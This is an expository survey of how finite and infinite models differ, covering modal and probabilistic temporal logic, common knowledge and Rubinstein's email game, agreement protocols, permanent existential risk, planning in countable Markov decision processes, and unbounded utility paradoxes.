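Merging states by filtration no longer works for claims about time. Suppose the states are the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, each step subtracts 1, and the agent shuts down at 0. "Every path leads to shutdown" is then true at every state. This claim and its subformulas have the same truth values at all states above 0, so filtration merges those states into one state with a link to itself. In the merged model, the agent could stay in that state forever, so the claim is false there.

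Other methods do work, however. As Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, recount, every satisfiable mu-calculus formula has a model whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. So the mu-calculus, unlike first-order logic, can express reachability, and its claims still transfer. (Adding probabilities destroys the property, since some probabilistic temporal formulas have only infinite models.)

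An infinite list of basic modal claims can still require an infinite model, as in first-order logic. For example, the claims "some next state has a shortest route to shutdown of exactly n steps", one for each n, can all be true only if there are infinitely many next states.

### Which first-order claims are modal

Two states are bisimilar if a player can always match a challenger's moves in the following game. One marker starts on each state. The challenger moves either marker along a link, and the player must move the other marker along a link to a state where the same basic facts hold. A single state with a link to itself is bisimilar to the start of an endless chain of states with the same facts, because the player can always make a matching move.

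Modal formulas never distinguish bisimilar states. Van Benthem proved a converse, that any first-order formula about a state that never distinguishes bisimilar states is equivalent to a modal formula. *Modal Logic Over Finite Structures* (Rosen 1995) proves the finite version. If a first-order formula about a state never distinguishes bisimilar states in finite structures, then it is equivalent to a modal formula on all finite structures.

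Otto (2003) points out in *Elementary Proof of the van Benthem-Rosen Characterisation Theorem* that neither theorem implies the other. The "better than" sentences show why. Their conjunction is false in every finite structure, so on finite structures it never distinguishes bisimilar states and is equivalent to the modal formula "false". But it is true of the endless chain and false of the bisimilar loop, so it has no modal equivalent over all structures.

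Otto gives one proof that works for both theorems. Suppose a formula nests its quantifiers q deep and never distinguishes bisimilar states. Otto takes any model, trims it to the states within 2^q − 1 steps of the starting state, and places q spare copies of both the full and the trimmed model beside each of the two. The copies don't affect bisimilarity because no links lead to them, but they let the duplicator in a q-round Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game answer any distant pick in an unused copy. The formula therefore can't depend on anything more than 2^q − 1 steps away, and a modal formula of depth 2^q − 1 can express it. Some formulas need the full depth. If the original model is finite, so is every model in the proof.

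The finite model property alone doesn't guarantee such a result. Two-variable logic has the property, yet Otto notes that the corresponding theorem for it fails on finite structures. For the mu-calculus, the corresponding theorem holds over all structures, but whether it holds on finite ones was still open when Canavoi and Otto revised *Cayley Structures and Common Knowledge* (2019) in 2021.

### Common knowledge

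Suppose Ann emails Bob to arrange a dinner. Once he has read the email, he knows the plan, but Ann doesn't know that he knows. If he replies and she reads it, she knows that he knows, but he doesn't know that she has read his reply. Each further reply adds one level. The plan is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, so no finite number of replies can make it common knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest that Ann and Bob phone each other instead.

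In a Kripke model, p is common knowledge at a world if p is true at every world reachable by following any number of links, whichever agents they belong to. A route between two worlds never needs to visit a world twice, so in a model with m worlds it needs fewer than m links. So if the first m levels of mutual knowledge hold, all higher levels do too.

In an infinite model, no finite number of levels of mutual knowledge is enough for common knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a message that arrives either at once or after one second. If it arrives at once, the receiver considers it possible that the sender sent it a second earlier. In that case, the sender would consider it possible that it had also arrived a second earlier, and then the receiver would consider it possible that the sender had sent it two seconds earlier, and so on. "The sender sent it no more than ten seconds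 before it really left" is true and is mutually known to 20 levels, but not to the 21st. If ten seconds is replaced with a year, mutual knowledge still fails, but at a higher level.

Compactness fails for the same reason. One counterexample is the list "everyone knows p", "everyone knows that everyone knows p" and so on, together with "p is not common knowledge". Any finite part of this list has a model, such as a long enough chain of worlds with p false only at the far end, but the whole list has no model, finite or infinite. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) traces the failure to common knowledge amounting to an infinite conjunction. A single formula that mentions common knowledge still has a finite model if it has any model. Canavoi and Otto proved an analogue of van Benthem's theorem for common knowledge, both over all structures and over finite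 ones.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that the gap between many levels of knowledge and common knowledge can change what rational players do. Two players each choose A or B, and chance decides which of two games they are in. Game a is the more likely. With M = 1 and L = 2 (any L > M > 0 will do), the payoffs are:

| Choices | Game a | Game b |
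|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 1 each |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 for A, −2 for B | 0 for A, −2 for B |

Only player 1 learns which game they are playing. If it is game b, her computer sends a message to player 2's computer, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer sent, then chooses an action.

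In game a, player 1 sends nothing and chooses A, which is never worse for her there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses probabilities of 0.51 for game a and 0.49 for game b. If ε is 1% and player 2 receives nothing, he should be about 99% sure that the game is a and that player 1 is choosing A, so he chooses A too.

Suppose player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The first has probability 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than a half, and in that case player 2 chooses A. B would therefore earn player 1 at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, while A would earn 0, so she chooses A. The same argument applies to player 2 after one confirmation, then to player 1 after two messages, and so on. Both players choose A however many messages arrive.

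Yet if it were common knowledge that the game is b, both choosing B would be an equilibrium (neither could gain by switching alone), and each would earn 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity, since B fails after any finite number of levels.

The result also depends on having no fixed maximum number of messages. Suppose the system sends one message and never confirms it. If player 2 chooses B whenever the message arrives, which is also his best choice, player 1 can choose B on learning that the game is b and expect a payoff of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. If the system stops after N messages, the players can both choose B only when all N arrive, which has probability 0.99^N, or 99% for one message and about 37% for a hundred. With any fixed maximum, the chance of coordination approaches 1 as the messages become more reliable, but with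 no maximum it stays at 0 for every positive ε.

People may not reason this way. In an experiment with a simpler game, *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) found that participants tried to coordinate as soon as they shared some knowledge. The paper's explanation is that people can't really distinguish a moderate number of levels of shared knowledge from common knowledge.

An algorithm can solve some coordination games even if they never end. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) proves this for every such game in which the current state becomes common knowledge infinitely often along every play.

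### Agreement between agents

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that such agents can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities. If each agent's information divides the worlds into finitely many cells, they agree after finitely many announcements.

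Suppose there are nine equally likely worlds, the true one is world 1, and the event is "the world is 3 or 4". The first agent can only tell which of the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true world. The second agent's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}.

1. The first agent announces 1/3. This rules out worlds 7 to 9, where it would have announced 0.
2. The second agent announces 1/2, which rules out worlds 5 and 6.
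3. The first agent announces 1/3 again. At world 4 it would now have announced 1, so this rules out world 4.
4. The second agent now also announces 1/3.

The first agent's number never changed, but repeating it gave the second agent new information. Each informative announcement splits at least one cell, and with D worlds an agent's cells can split at most D − 1 times. Once a full round of announcements splits nothing, the probabilities are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies. With infinitely many worlds, Aumann's theorem still holds, but the splitting may never stop. The agents may then get ever closer to agreement without their probabilities becoming common knowledge after any finite number of announcements.

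Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats AI alignment as an agreement problem of this kind. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks, each with at most D possible states. The agents may start with different priors. For each task, their expected scores must end up within ε of each other, and the total chance of failure must be at most δ. Nayebi proves that agents with unlimited computing power can do this with on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

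| As this grows | Messages that are enough | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, M | Grow like M in one term and M³ in the other | Grow at least like M |
| Agents, N | Grow like N² in one term and N⁷ in the other | Grow at least like N² |
| States per task, D | Grow like D | Grow at least like D for one class of protocols |

The last row covers protocols in which each bit shifts beliefs by a limited factor and the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way. Nayebi's lower bound for protocols in general doesn't depend on D.

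The number of states, D, enters the upper bound only through the search for a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, some agent's cells split after at most about N messages. At most about ND splits can occur, so the search takes at most about N²D messages per task. This bound is useless if D is infinite. Once the agents share a prior, however, the bound on the number of further messages they need for approximate agreement doesn't depend on D, so it covers finite state spaces of every size.

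For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound on time is exponential in D. He also proves that, for a family of sampling-based protocols, two agents whose priors differ by ν may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange any messages. If ν is around e^(−D), this number is also exponential in D, or roughly 500 million samples for D = 20 states. But this exponential growth comes from Nayebi's choice to make ν shrink exponentially as D grows, which a large state space does not require.

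## When a permanent risk must end in disaster

If a disaster always remains possible in a Markov chain, it will eventually happen with probability one when the chain has finitely many states, but it may never happen when there are infinitely many.

"Always remains possible" means that from every state the chain can reach, some sequence of moves with positive probability leads to the disaster. If the chain has n states, a shortest route to the disaster has at most n − 1 moves, because it never visits a state twice. The probability of following that route is the product of the probabilities of its moves, which is positive. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these route probabilities, ε, is also positive. Wherever the chain is, the chance of disaster within the next n steps is at least ε. The chance of avoiding disaster is therefore at most 1 − ε for n steps and at most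 (1 − ε)ᵏ for kn steps, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

For example, suppose a normal machine becomes faulty with probability 0.1 each day. A faulty machine causes a disaster the next day with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns to normal. From either state, the chance of disaster within two days is at least 0.01, so the chance of getting through 1,000 days is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. (The exact figure is about 0.01%.)

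The proof uses finiteness twice, once to limit the length of the routes and once to find a smallest probability. In an infinite chain, the routes can be arbitrarily long or the probabilities arbitrarily small, and either can make the conclusion fail.

Suppose disaster is possible at every step, but its probability is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. The chance of avoiding it forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289. This chain needs infinitely many states ("safe at step 1", "safe at step 2" and so on) because the probability of disaster is different at every step.

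In the other kind of escape, no single move becomes unlikely, but the agent gets further from disaster. Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues give an example in *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL* in which every choice has probability 1/2. The agent starts one position from disaster, and each move takes it either one position closer or two positions further away. Let q be the chance that it ever gets one position closer than it is now. Then q = 1/2 + q³/2, because after moving two positions away it has to come three positions closer, one at a time. The agent drifts away on average, so q is less than 1, and the equation's only other positive solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The agent therefore escapes for ever with probability of about 0.382, although from any position a long enough run of moves towards disaster would still reach it.

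### Constant and falling hazards

The hazard at a step is the chance of disaster at that step if none has happened yet. The chance of surviving forever is the product of (1 − hazard) over all steps. If every hazard is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

| Hazard at each step | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
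| 1% every time | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 1%, then half as much each time | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The second row shows that a hazard can fall towards zero and still make disaster certain, because it doesn't fall fast enough.

A short track record is weak evidence about which row applies. If each step is a year, the chance of surviving the first ten years is about 0.90 with a constant 1% hazard and 0.98 with a hazard that starts at 1% and halves each year. Ten safe years therefore favor the halving hazard only slightly, even though disaster is certain under the constant hazard and will probably never happen under the halving one.

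### The claim in a probabilistic logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, is a language for claims of this kind. Each formula is true or false at each state of a Markov chain. Formulas combine basic facts using "not", "and" and conditions on the probability that something happens at the next step (X), eventually (F), at every step (G), or until something else does (U). F and U can also have a time limit. A subscript gives the required probability. For example, G₌₁(request ⇒ F₌₁ granted) means that, with probability one, every request is followed with probability one by a grant.

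If d stands for "disaster", the negation of the permanent-risk claim is G_{>0}(¬d ∧ F_{>0} d), which means that, with positive probability, disaster never happens even though it remains possible at every step. Both infinite chains above satisfy this formula, but no finite chain does. The proof is the same as before, applied only to the states from which disaster is possible. So in a finite model, an agent that survives for ever must, with probability one, reach a state from which disaster is impossible.

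Ordinary temporal logics, which have the small-model property, use paths in place of PCTL's probabilities. In them, the corresponding formula is true if some path never reaches disaster but always has a branch that leads to it. Two states, "safe" and "disaster", are enough to satisfy it if "safe" links to both. One path then stays at "safe" for ever, but in a finite Markov chain with the same links, that path has probability zero.

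Brázdil and colleagues also consider a stronger formula, in which disaster is always possible at the next step and yet may never happen. Any chain that satisfies it must have transition probabilities with no positive lower bound, so the random walk away from disaster doesn't satisfy it.

### Can any system meet the specification?

Suppose a designer has a long list of requirements for a system, such as that every request has at least a 99% chance of an answer and that the chance of ever leaking data is at most 0.1%. Before building anything, the designer may want to know whether any system could meet them all. If the requirements are written in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), this is the satisfiability problem. One version considers only finite systems, and the other also allows infinite ones.

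For a fixed number of states, an algorithm can answer the question by treating the unknown transition probabilities as variables and solving a problem about real numbers. As with first-order sentences, trying ever larger numbers of states settles every case only if there is a computable limit on how many to try.

Brázdil and colleagues conjectured in 2008 that PCTL satisfiability was decidable. In *The Satisfiability Problem for a Quantitative Fragment of PCTL* (2021), Chodil and Kučera still hoped that their methods might lead to a proof. They also explained why merging states, which works for ordinary modal formulas, fails here. Suppose a state has two equally likely successors, and the condition is that the chance of eventually reaching a goal is at least 0.2. If the successors' chances are 0.1 and 0.25, the state's own chance is 0.175, which is too low. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, it is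 0.25, which is high enough. In both cases only the second successor meets the condition, so knowing which successors meet it isn't enough to determine whether the state does.

In *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable*, Chodil and Kučera (2026) prove that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula has a finite model, a result they first published in 2024. For any program with counters, they construct a formula that always has a model, but has a finite one only if the program passes through finitely many configurations. The problem is undecidable even for formulas that combine a condition on the starting state with a rule for all later states, where neither refers to anything more than two steps ahead. In a talk of the same title, Kučera (2026) concludes that no computable function limits how large a finite model may need to be.

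The problem is even harder when infinite systems are allowed. Chodil and Kučera proved in 2025 that general PCTL satisfiability lies beyond the arithmetical hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating phrases of the form "for every number" and "there is a number" it takes to state them in terms of something an algorithm can check. The halting problem needs only one such phrase, "there is a number of steps after which the machine halts". Even a device that could answer every question of some fixed rank in the hierarchy couldn't decide general PCTL satisfiability.

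The proof starts with a program that has two counters and may choose between instructions. It constructs a formula that has a model exactly when some endless run of the program returns to certain instructions infinitely often. The main difficulty is storing a counter, which can grow without limit, in a chain that the formula can describe only through probabilities. Chodil and Kučera represent each value by a pair of probabilities. With one choice of constants, 0 is (0.0833, 0.0667), 1 is about (0.0679, 0.0045) and 2 is about (0.0668, 0.0003).

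A single probability would not be enough, because a formula can constrain the average over a state's possible successors, but several wrong values may have the right average. The pairs are corners of a convex region, and the rest of the formula keeps every stored pair inside that region. A corner is never an average of other points in the region, so if the average is the right pair, every successor must store that pair.

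If a designer's system must be finite, an algorithm can recognize every specification that some system can meet, but no algorithm can recognize every impossible one. The same is true of first-order sentences. If infinite systems are allowed, no algorithm can do either. In this respect PCTL is worse than first-order logic, where an algorithm can at least list all the contradictions. An algorithm can still check whether a given finite chain meets a specification.

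Many restricted specifications remain decidable. In *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, Křetínský and Rotar (2018) proved the results in the third and fourth rows below. In those two rows and the last row, "not" applies only to basic facts.

| Form of the specification | Can an algorithm decide whether any system meets it? | Can it decide whether a finite system does? |
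|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities 0 and 1 appear | Yes | Yes |
| It concerns only a bounded number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| "Always, with probability one", applied to a combination of "and", "eventually" with any minimum probability, and "always, with probability one" | Yes | Yes, with the same answer |
| "Always" with any minimum probability, applied to any combination of "and", "or", "eventually" and "always" | Left open by Křetínský and Rotar | Yes |
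| Any combination of "and", "or", "eventually" and "always", with any probabilities | No | No |

In the third row, any formula that has a model has a finite one with no more states than the formula has symbols, so if no finite system can satisfy a formula, no infinite system can either. The permanent-risk formula belongs to the first row. For formulas of that kind, the algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues can detect when only an infinite model exists and produce a finite description of it. For the permanent-risk formula, the model described has hazards of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and a survival chance of about 0.69.

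### Risks to humanity's future

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's growing power puts its future at ever-increasing risk, and that this is unsustainable. He calls the alternative "existential security", meaning a low risk of extinction or other permanent loss of humanity's potential that stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his numerical example. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe, because the risks across all future centuries would add up to only 10%.

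David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines what a constant hazard implies for the value of reducing risk. In the simplest model, every century has value v and carries the same extinction risk r. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, then gains v and faces the same prospects again. The expected value V of the future therefore satisfies V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. Since survival is worth v + V = v/r, the gain is fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth v/2, whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%.

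The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk per century is 20% for three centuries and 0.1% afterwards, the future is worth about 513 centuries, and halving this century's risk adds about 64. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils" hypothesis for the view that risk is high now but will soon drop to a low level. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the perils would have to last less than 50 centuries, with a risk below 1% per century afterwards, and Thorstad finds three arguments for the hypothesis unconvincing.

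Extinction is still certain eventually in this version, because the later risk is constant. If risk falls as Ord describes, humanity has at least a 90% chance of reaching any given future century, so the sum that defines V is infinite. Thorstad's low values therefore depend both on risk being high today and on it not falling in this way.

In place of finiteness, the argument needs the premise that the hazard never drops below some fixed positive level. In a finite chain where disaster always remains possible, the number of states guarantees a minimum chance of disaster over each block of n steps. In an argument about humanity, the premise needs a separate defence. One possible defence is that some danger arrives at a steady rate that nobody can reduce. Another is that a civilisation with limited resources can be in only finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them.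 But the second defence also requires that none of those states be permanently safe, and the minimum chance it guarantees could be far too small to matter before the stars burn out.

The assumption that a hazard keeps falling also needs a defence. Ord suggests that some work, such as building institutions and understanding the risks, reduces danger in many later centuries as well, so constant effort could make the risk fall over time. He also suggests that humanity may run out of new technologies and hence of new technological risks. This second reason is weaker, because the old risks would remain, possibly at a constant rate. In a model with fixed probabilities, a hazard can keep falling without ever reaching zero only if the model has infinitely many states, so something such as accumulated knowledge would have to keep growing.

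For a finite future, neither premise is necessary. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years. Such a low figure is hard to justify.

Uncertainty about the hazard also affects the estimated chance of survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, contrasts Nicholas Stern's figure for annual extinction risk, 0.1%, with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that it is at least ten times too high. Over 10,000 years, a constant annual risk of 0.1% gives a survival chance of about 0.005%, and a constant 0.01% gives 37%. Someone who finds the two equally credible should put the chance at about 18%. Using their average, 0.055%, as a constant annual risk would give only 0.4%. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it becomes that the lower figure is right, so the hazard this person should expect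 falls over time even though both candidate hazards are constant.

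## Planning with infinitely many states, steps or outcomes

An agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy for the standard objectives. With infinitely many states, it may have no best policy, because every policy it could choose may be worse than some other one.

In the finite case, the best policy can also be simple. Suppose an agent maximises discounted reward in an MDP with n states and m actions in each. There are only mⁿ deterministic stationary policies, so one of them earns at least as much as any other. Memory and randomness can't improve on it, because future rewards depend only on the current state and later choices, so an action that is best on one visit to a state is best on every visit. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, note that deterministic stationary policies are also enough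 in finite MDPs for many other objectives, including reaching a goal, avoiding a bad state for ever and visiting a goal infinitely often. However, an agent in a hallway that must keep visiting both the left and right rooms has to remember which one it visited last, or flip a coin. An agent with a deadline, like the robot in the earlier example, has to know how much time is left.

### The agent that never stops

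Suppose an agent can stop or wait at each step. It gets a reward of 1 − 1/(n + 1) if it stops at step n, and 0 if it never stops. The reward is 0.5 for stopping at step 1, 0.9 at step 9 and 0.99 at step 99.

If the agent has to stop by step N, its best policy is to wait until step N and then stop. As N grows, the value of this policy approaches 1. But the policy approaches "wait at every step", because the best policy waits at any given step once N is larger than that step. Waiting at every step gives a payoff of 0, the lowest available. Unlike the charging robot from the first section, this agent has no best policy when there is no deadline, because whenever it plans to stop, stopping one step later would give a higher payoff.

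A designer can still ask for something achievable. "Earn within 0.01 of the highest possible value" is satisfied by stopping at step 99. "Stop only when no later step would pay more" makes the agent wait for ever. (Agents that act on proofs can procrastinate in a similar way.)

### What the agent has to remember

Even policies that come close to the best value can need unlimited memory. Suppose a delivery robot leaves its depot every day by one of infinitely many routes. Route i destroys the robot with probability 1/2ⁱ, and otherwise the robot returns. Its aim is never to be destroyed.

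If the robot's policy is deterministic and has finite memory, it uses only finitely many routes, so the daily risk never falls below that of the safest one and the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually. Kiefer and colleagues prove that randomising doesn't help. With unlimited memory, however, the robot could take route 8 on the first day, route 9 on the second and so on. The risks would then add up to 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128, so it would survive for ever with a probability of more than 99%. Starting one route later always halves the total risk, so again there is no best policy.

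To follow such a plan, the robot needs a step counter, which records how many steps it has taken. A policy that depends only on the current state and the step number is called a Markov strategy. The counter can grow without limit, but the robot can't store anything else in it.

In 1979 T. P. Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough memory for an agent that wants to visit a goal infinitely often and will accept a policy slightly short of the best value. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues proved in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) that it isn't, but that a step counter plus one bit is enough. Such a policy, which they call "1-bit Markov", bases each action on the current state, the step number and a bit that it can change.

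Their counterexample is an endless series of regions, each containing goals. Each attempt to reach a goal risks a fatal accident. An agent that never tries reaches no goals, and one that always tries will almost surely have an accident. A better agent sets its bit to 0 when it enters a region and tries to reach a goal. Once it has reached one, it sets the bit to 1 and takes no more risks until the next region. It can make its total risk as small as it likes by taking no risks in the first k regions, for a large enough k.

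Without the bit, an agent has to behave the same way in a state whether or not it has already reached a goal in that region. Kiefer and colleagues prove that its chance of an accident in each region is therefore at least 0.008 times its chance of reaching a goal there without an accident. The agent has a chance of surviving only if its risks over all regions have a finite sum. But then its chances of reaching goals also have a finite sum, so it reaches only finitely many. A step counter doesn't help, because the example can be padded with extra steps until each state is reachable at only one time.

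*Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to a much larger class of objectives. In these objectives, each state has a number from a finite list, and a run succeeds if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. One extra bit is enough however long the list is. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) studies objectives based on rewards. For some of these, the agent must also keep a running total of its rewards.

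The table shows what an agent must remember, besides its current state, to get arbitrarily close to the best achievable probability of success.

| Aim | Finitely many states | Infinitely many states, each with finitely many possible next states | Infinitely many states, some with infinitely many possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal at least once | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Never reach a bad state | Nothing | Nothing | Step number |
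| Visit a goal infinitely often | Nothing | Step number and one bit | Step number and one bit |
| Keep the long-run average reward from being negative | Nothing | Step number and total reward | Step number and total reward |

The last row holds even if no state has more than two possible next states and every reward is −1, 0 or 1. In the third row, the agent needs memory only to approach a value that no policy reaches. If some policy reaches the best value, a deterministic stationary policy reaches it too.

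### When a long finite plan is good enough

Finite plans are a reliable guide to endless ones if the agent discounts future rewards and every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R. With a discount factor γ below 1, the rewards after the first H steps are worth at most

γᴴR + γᴴ⁺¹R + γᴴ⁺²R + … = γᴴR/(1 − γ).

This bound holds for every policy and any number of states. Suppose γ = 0.99 and R = 1, so the total return can be as high as 100. The error is then at most 0.01 if 0.99ᴴ is at most 0.0001, which first happens at H = 917. An agent that follows the best 917-step plan and then acts arbitrarily therefore gets within 0.01 of the best achievable value. With γ = 0.999, it would have to plan 11,508 steps ahead.

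As with the charging robot, the guarantee covers the value of the plan but not the agent's behaviour.

Discounting also gives the agent a best policy in the stopping example. With γ = 0.99, stopping at step n is worth 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1), which is highest at steps 9 and 10, where it is about 0.822.

Even with discounting, an agent with infinitely many actions may have no optimal policy. For example, if action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, no action is best. But if each state has finitely many actions, one of them has the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Choosing that action in every state is an optimal policy, even with infinitely many states.

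A similar condition guarantees a best strategy for avoiding a bad state, even without discounting. Kiefer and colleagues (2017) explain that if every state has finitely many possible next states, the agent can always move to the one that gives it the highest chance of staying safe forever. The delivery robot couldn't do this because it had no safest route.

Suppose we make each of the robot's choices finite by placing the routes along an endless corridor. At each door, it can either leave by that route or walk on to the next, safer one. It now has an optimal policy for avoiding destruction, which is to walk down the corridor for ever, but then it never delivers anything. If it also has to return to the depot infinitely often, it needs unlimited memory again.

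### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Even a single choice can have infinitely many possible outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. In the basic version of the theorem, each lottery has finitely many outcomes, so its expected utility is a finite sum. If there are infinitely many outcomes and utility has no upper limit, the sum may be infinite or undefined.

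The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility. If the game ends after N tosses, with no prize if they were all tails, its expected utility is N. Without a limit, its expected utility is infinite, although every prize is finite. An agent that maximizes expected utility would therefore give up any prize it had won, and pay a fee, to play again. A late cutoff doesn't approximate the full game, as it would with discounted rewards, because the part left out always has infinite expected utility.

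An agent might face such gambles all the time. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent in an environment that turns each input into an output. Like AIXI, the agent assigns some probability to every computable environment that fits its observations. A computable function sets a positive lower bound on these probabilities. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any input it hasn't yet tried is undefined.

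A computable utility function always gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded, because short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the chosen input. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n, much like the busy beaver function in computability theory. The probabilities of the corresponding environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset this growth. For infinitely many environments, probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

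*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this to agents that interact with an environment repeatedly and care only about what they perceive. If their utility function is computable and has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so they can't use it to choose between policies. To avoid this, de Blanc suggests giving the agent a bounded utility function, having it consider fewer environments, making it care about something other than its perceptions, or using an uncomputable utility function. One such uncomputable function is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's sequence of perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value.

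### Contradictions without a utility function

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) shows that these problems arise even without the formula for expected utility, if we assume only that the agent has preferences between lotteries.

Suppose there are prizes of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and the agent would always swap a prize for a coin flip between the next prize and nothing. It would also swap nothing for a coin flip between nothing and the prize of 1. Now consider this lottery:

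| Prize | Nothing | 1 | 3 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

If we replace every outcome with the coin flip that the agent prefers to it, the new chance of winning 1 is half of 1/2, the new chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, and so on. The new chance of nothing is half of all the old chances together, or 1/2. These are the same chances as before, so the lottery has not changed. But by the principle of dominance, improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, so the agent must prefer this lottery to itself.

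It gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... They contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, ... to the expected utility. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is worse than nothing. If we leave the first outcome by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every part is better than nothing. The lottery should therefore be both better and worse than nothing. This argument uses a weaker form of dominance, on which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome (and likewise for worse).

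Christiano also derives a contradiction without assuming dominance. This version assumes transitivity, a mild condition on coin flips between two lotteries, and that if every lottery in a mixture is exactly as good as a given outcome, so is the mixture. All three arguments mix infinitely many lotteries at once, which the theorem for finite lotteries does not require.

### Bounded utility and weaker axioms

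The simplest reply is that utility is bounded. If all utilities lie between 0 and M, outcomes with total probability p contribute at most pM to expected utility. The agent can then ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, just as a discounting agent can ignore the distant future.

Independent arguments also support a bound on utility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* cites Vann McGee's proof that an agent with unbounded utility will, under reasonable assumptions about its beliefs, accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Robert Aumann's argument that such an agent would give up a long and happy life for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.

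But a bound also leads to strange choices. Suppose an agent's utility increases with its lifespan but never reaches its maximum. Once its expected lifespan gives it more than 99.9% of that maximum, it would refuse to take a 0.1% risk of getting nothing, however many extra years it was offered. Some people say they value life without any such limit, and Christiano notes that "reject unbounded utilities" is an odd instruction to give someone who has those preferences.

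Another reply, suggested by a commenter on Christiano's post, keeps utility unbounded but allows only lotteries in which extreme outcomes are improbable enough for expected utility to be finite. Any finite mixture of these lotteries is also allowed, but the infinite mixtures used in the proofs can be ruled out. Christiano answered that real beliefs may already violate this restriction, because the expected number of happy people in the universe seems to diverge, as the expected payoff of a St Petersburg gamble does. An agent that assigns any positive probability to encountering a St Petersburg gamble also violates the restriction.

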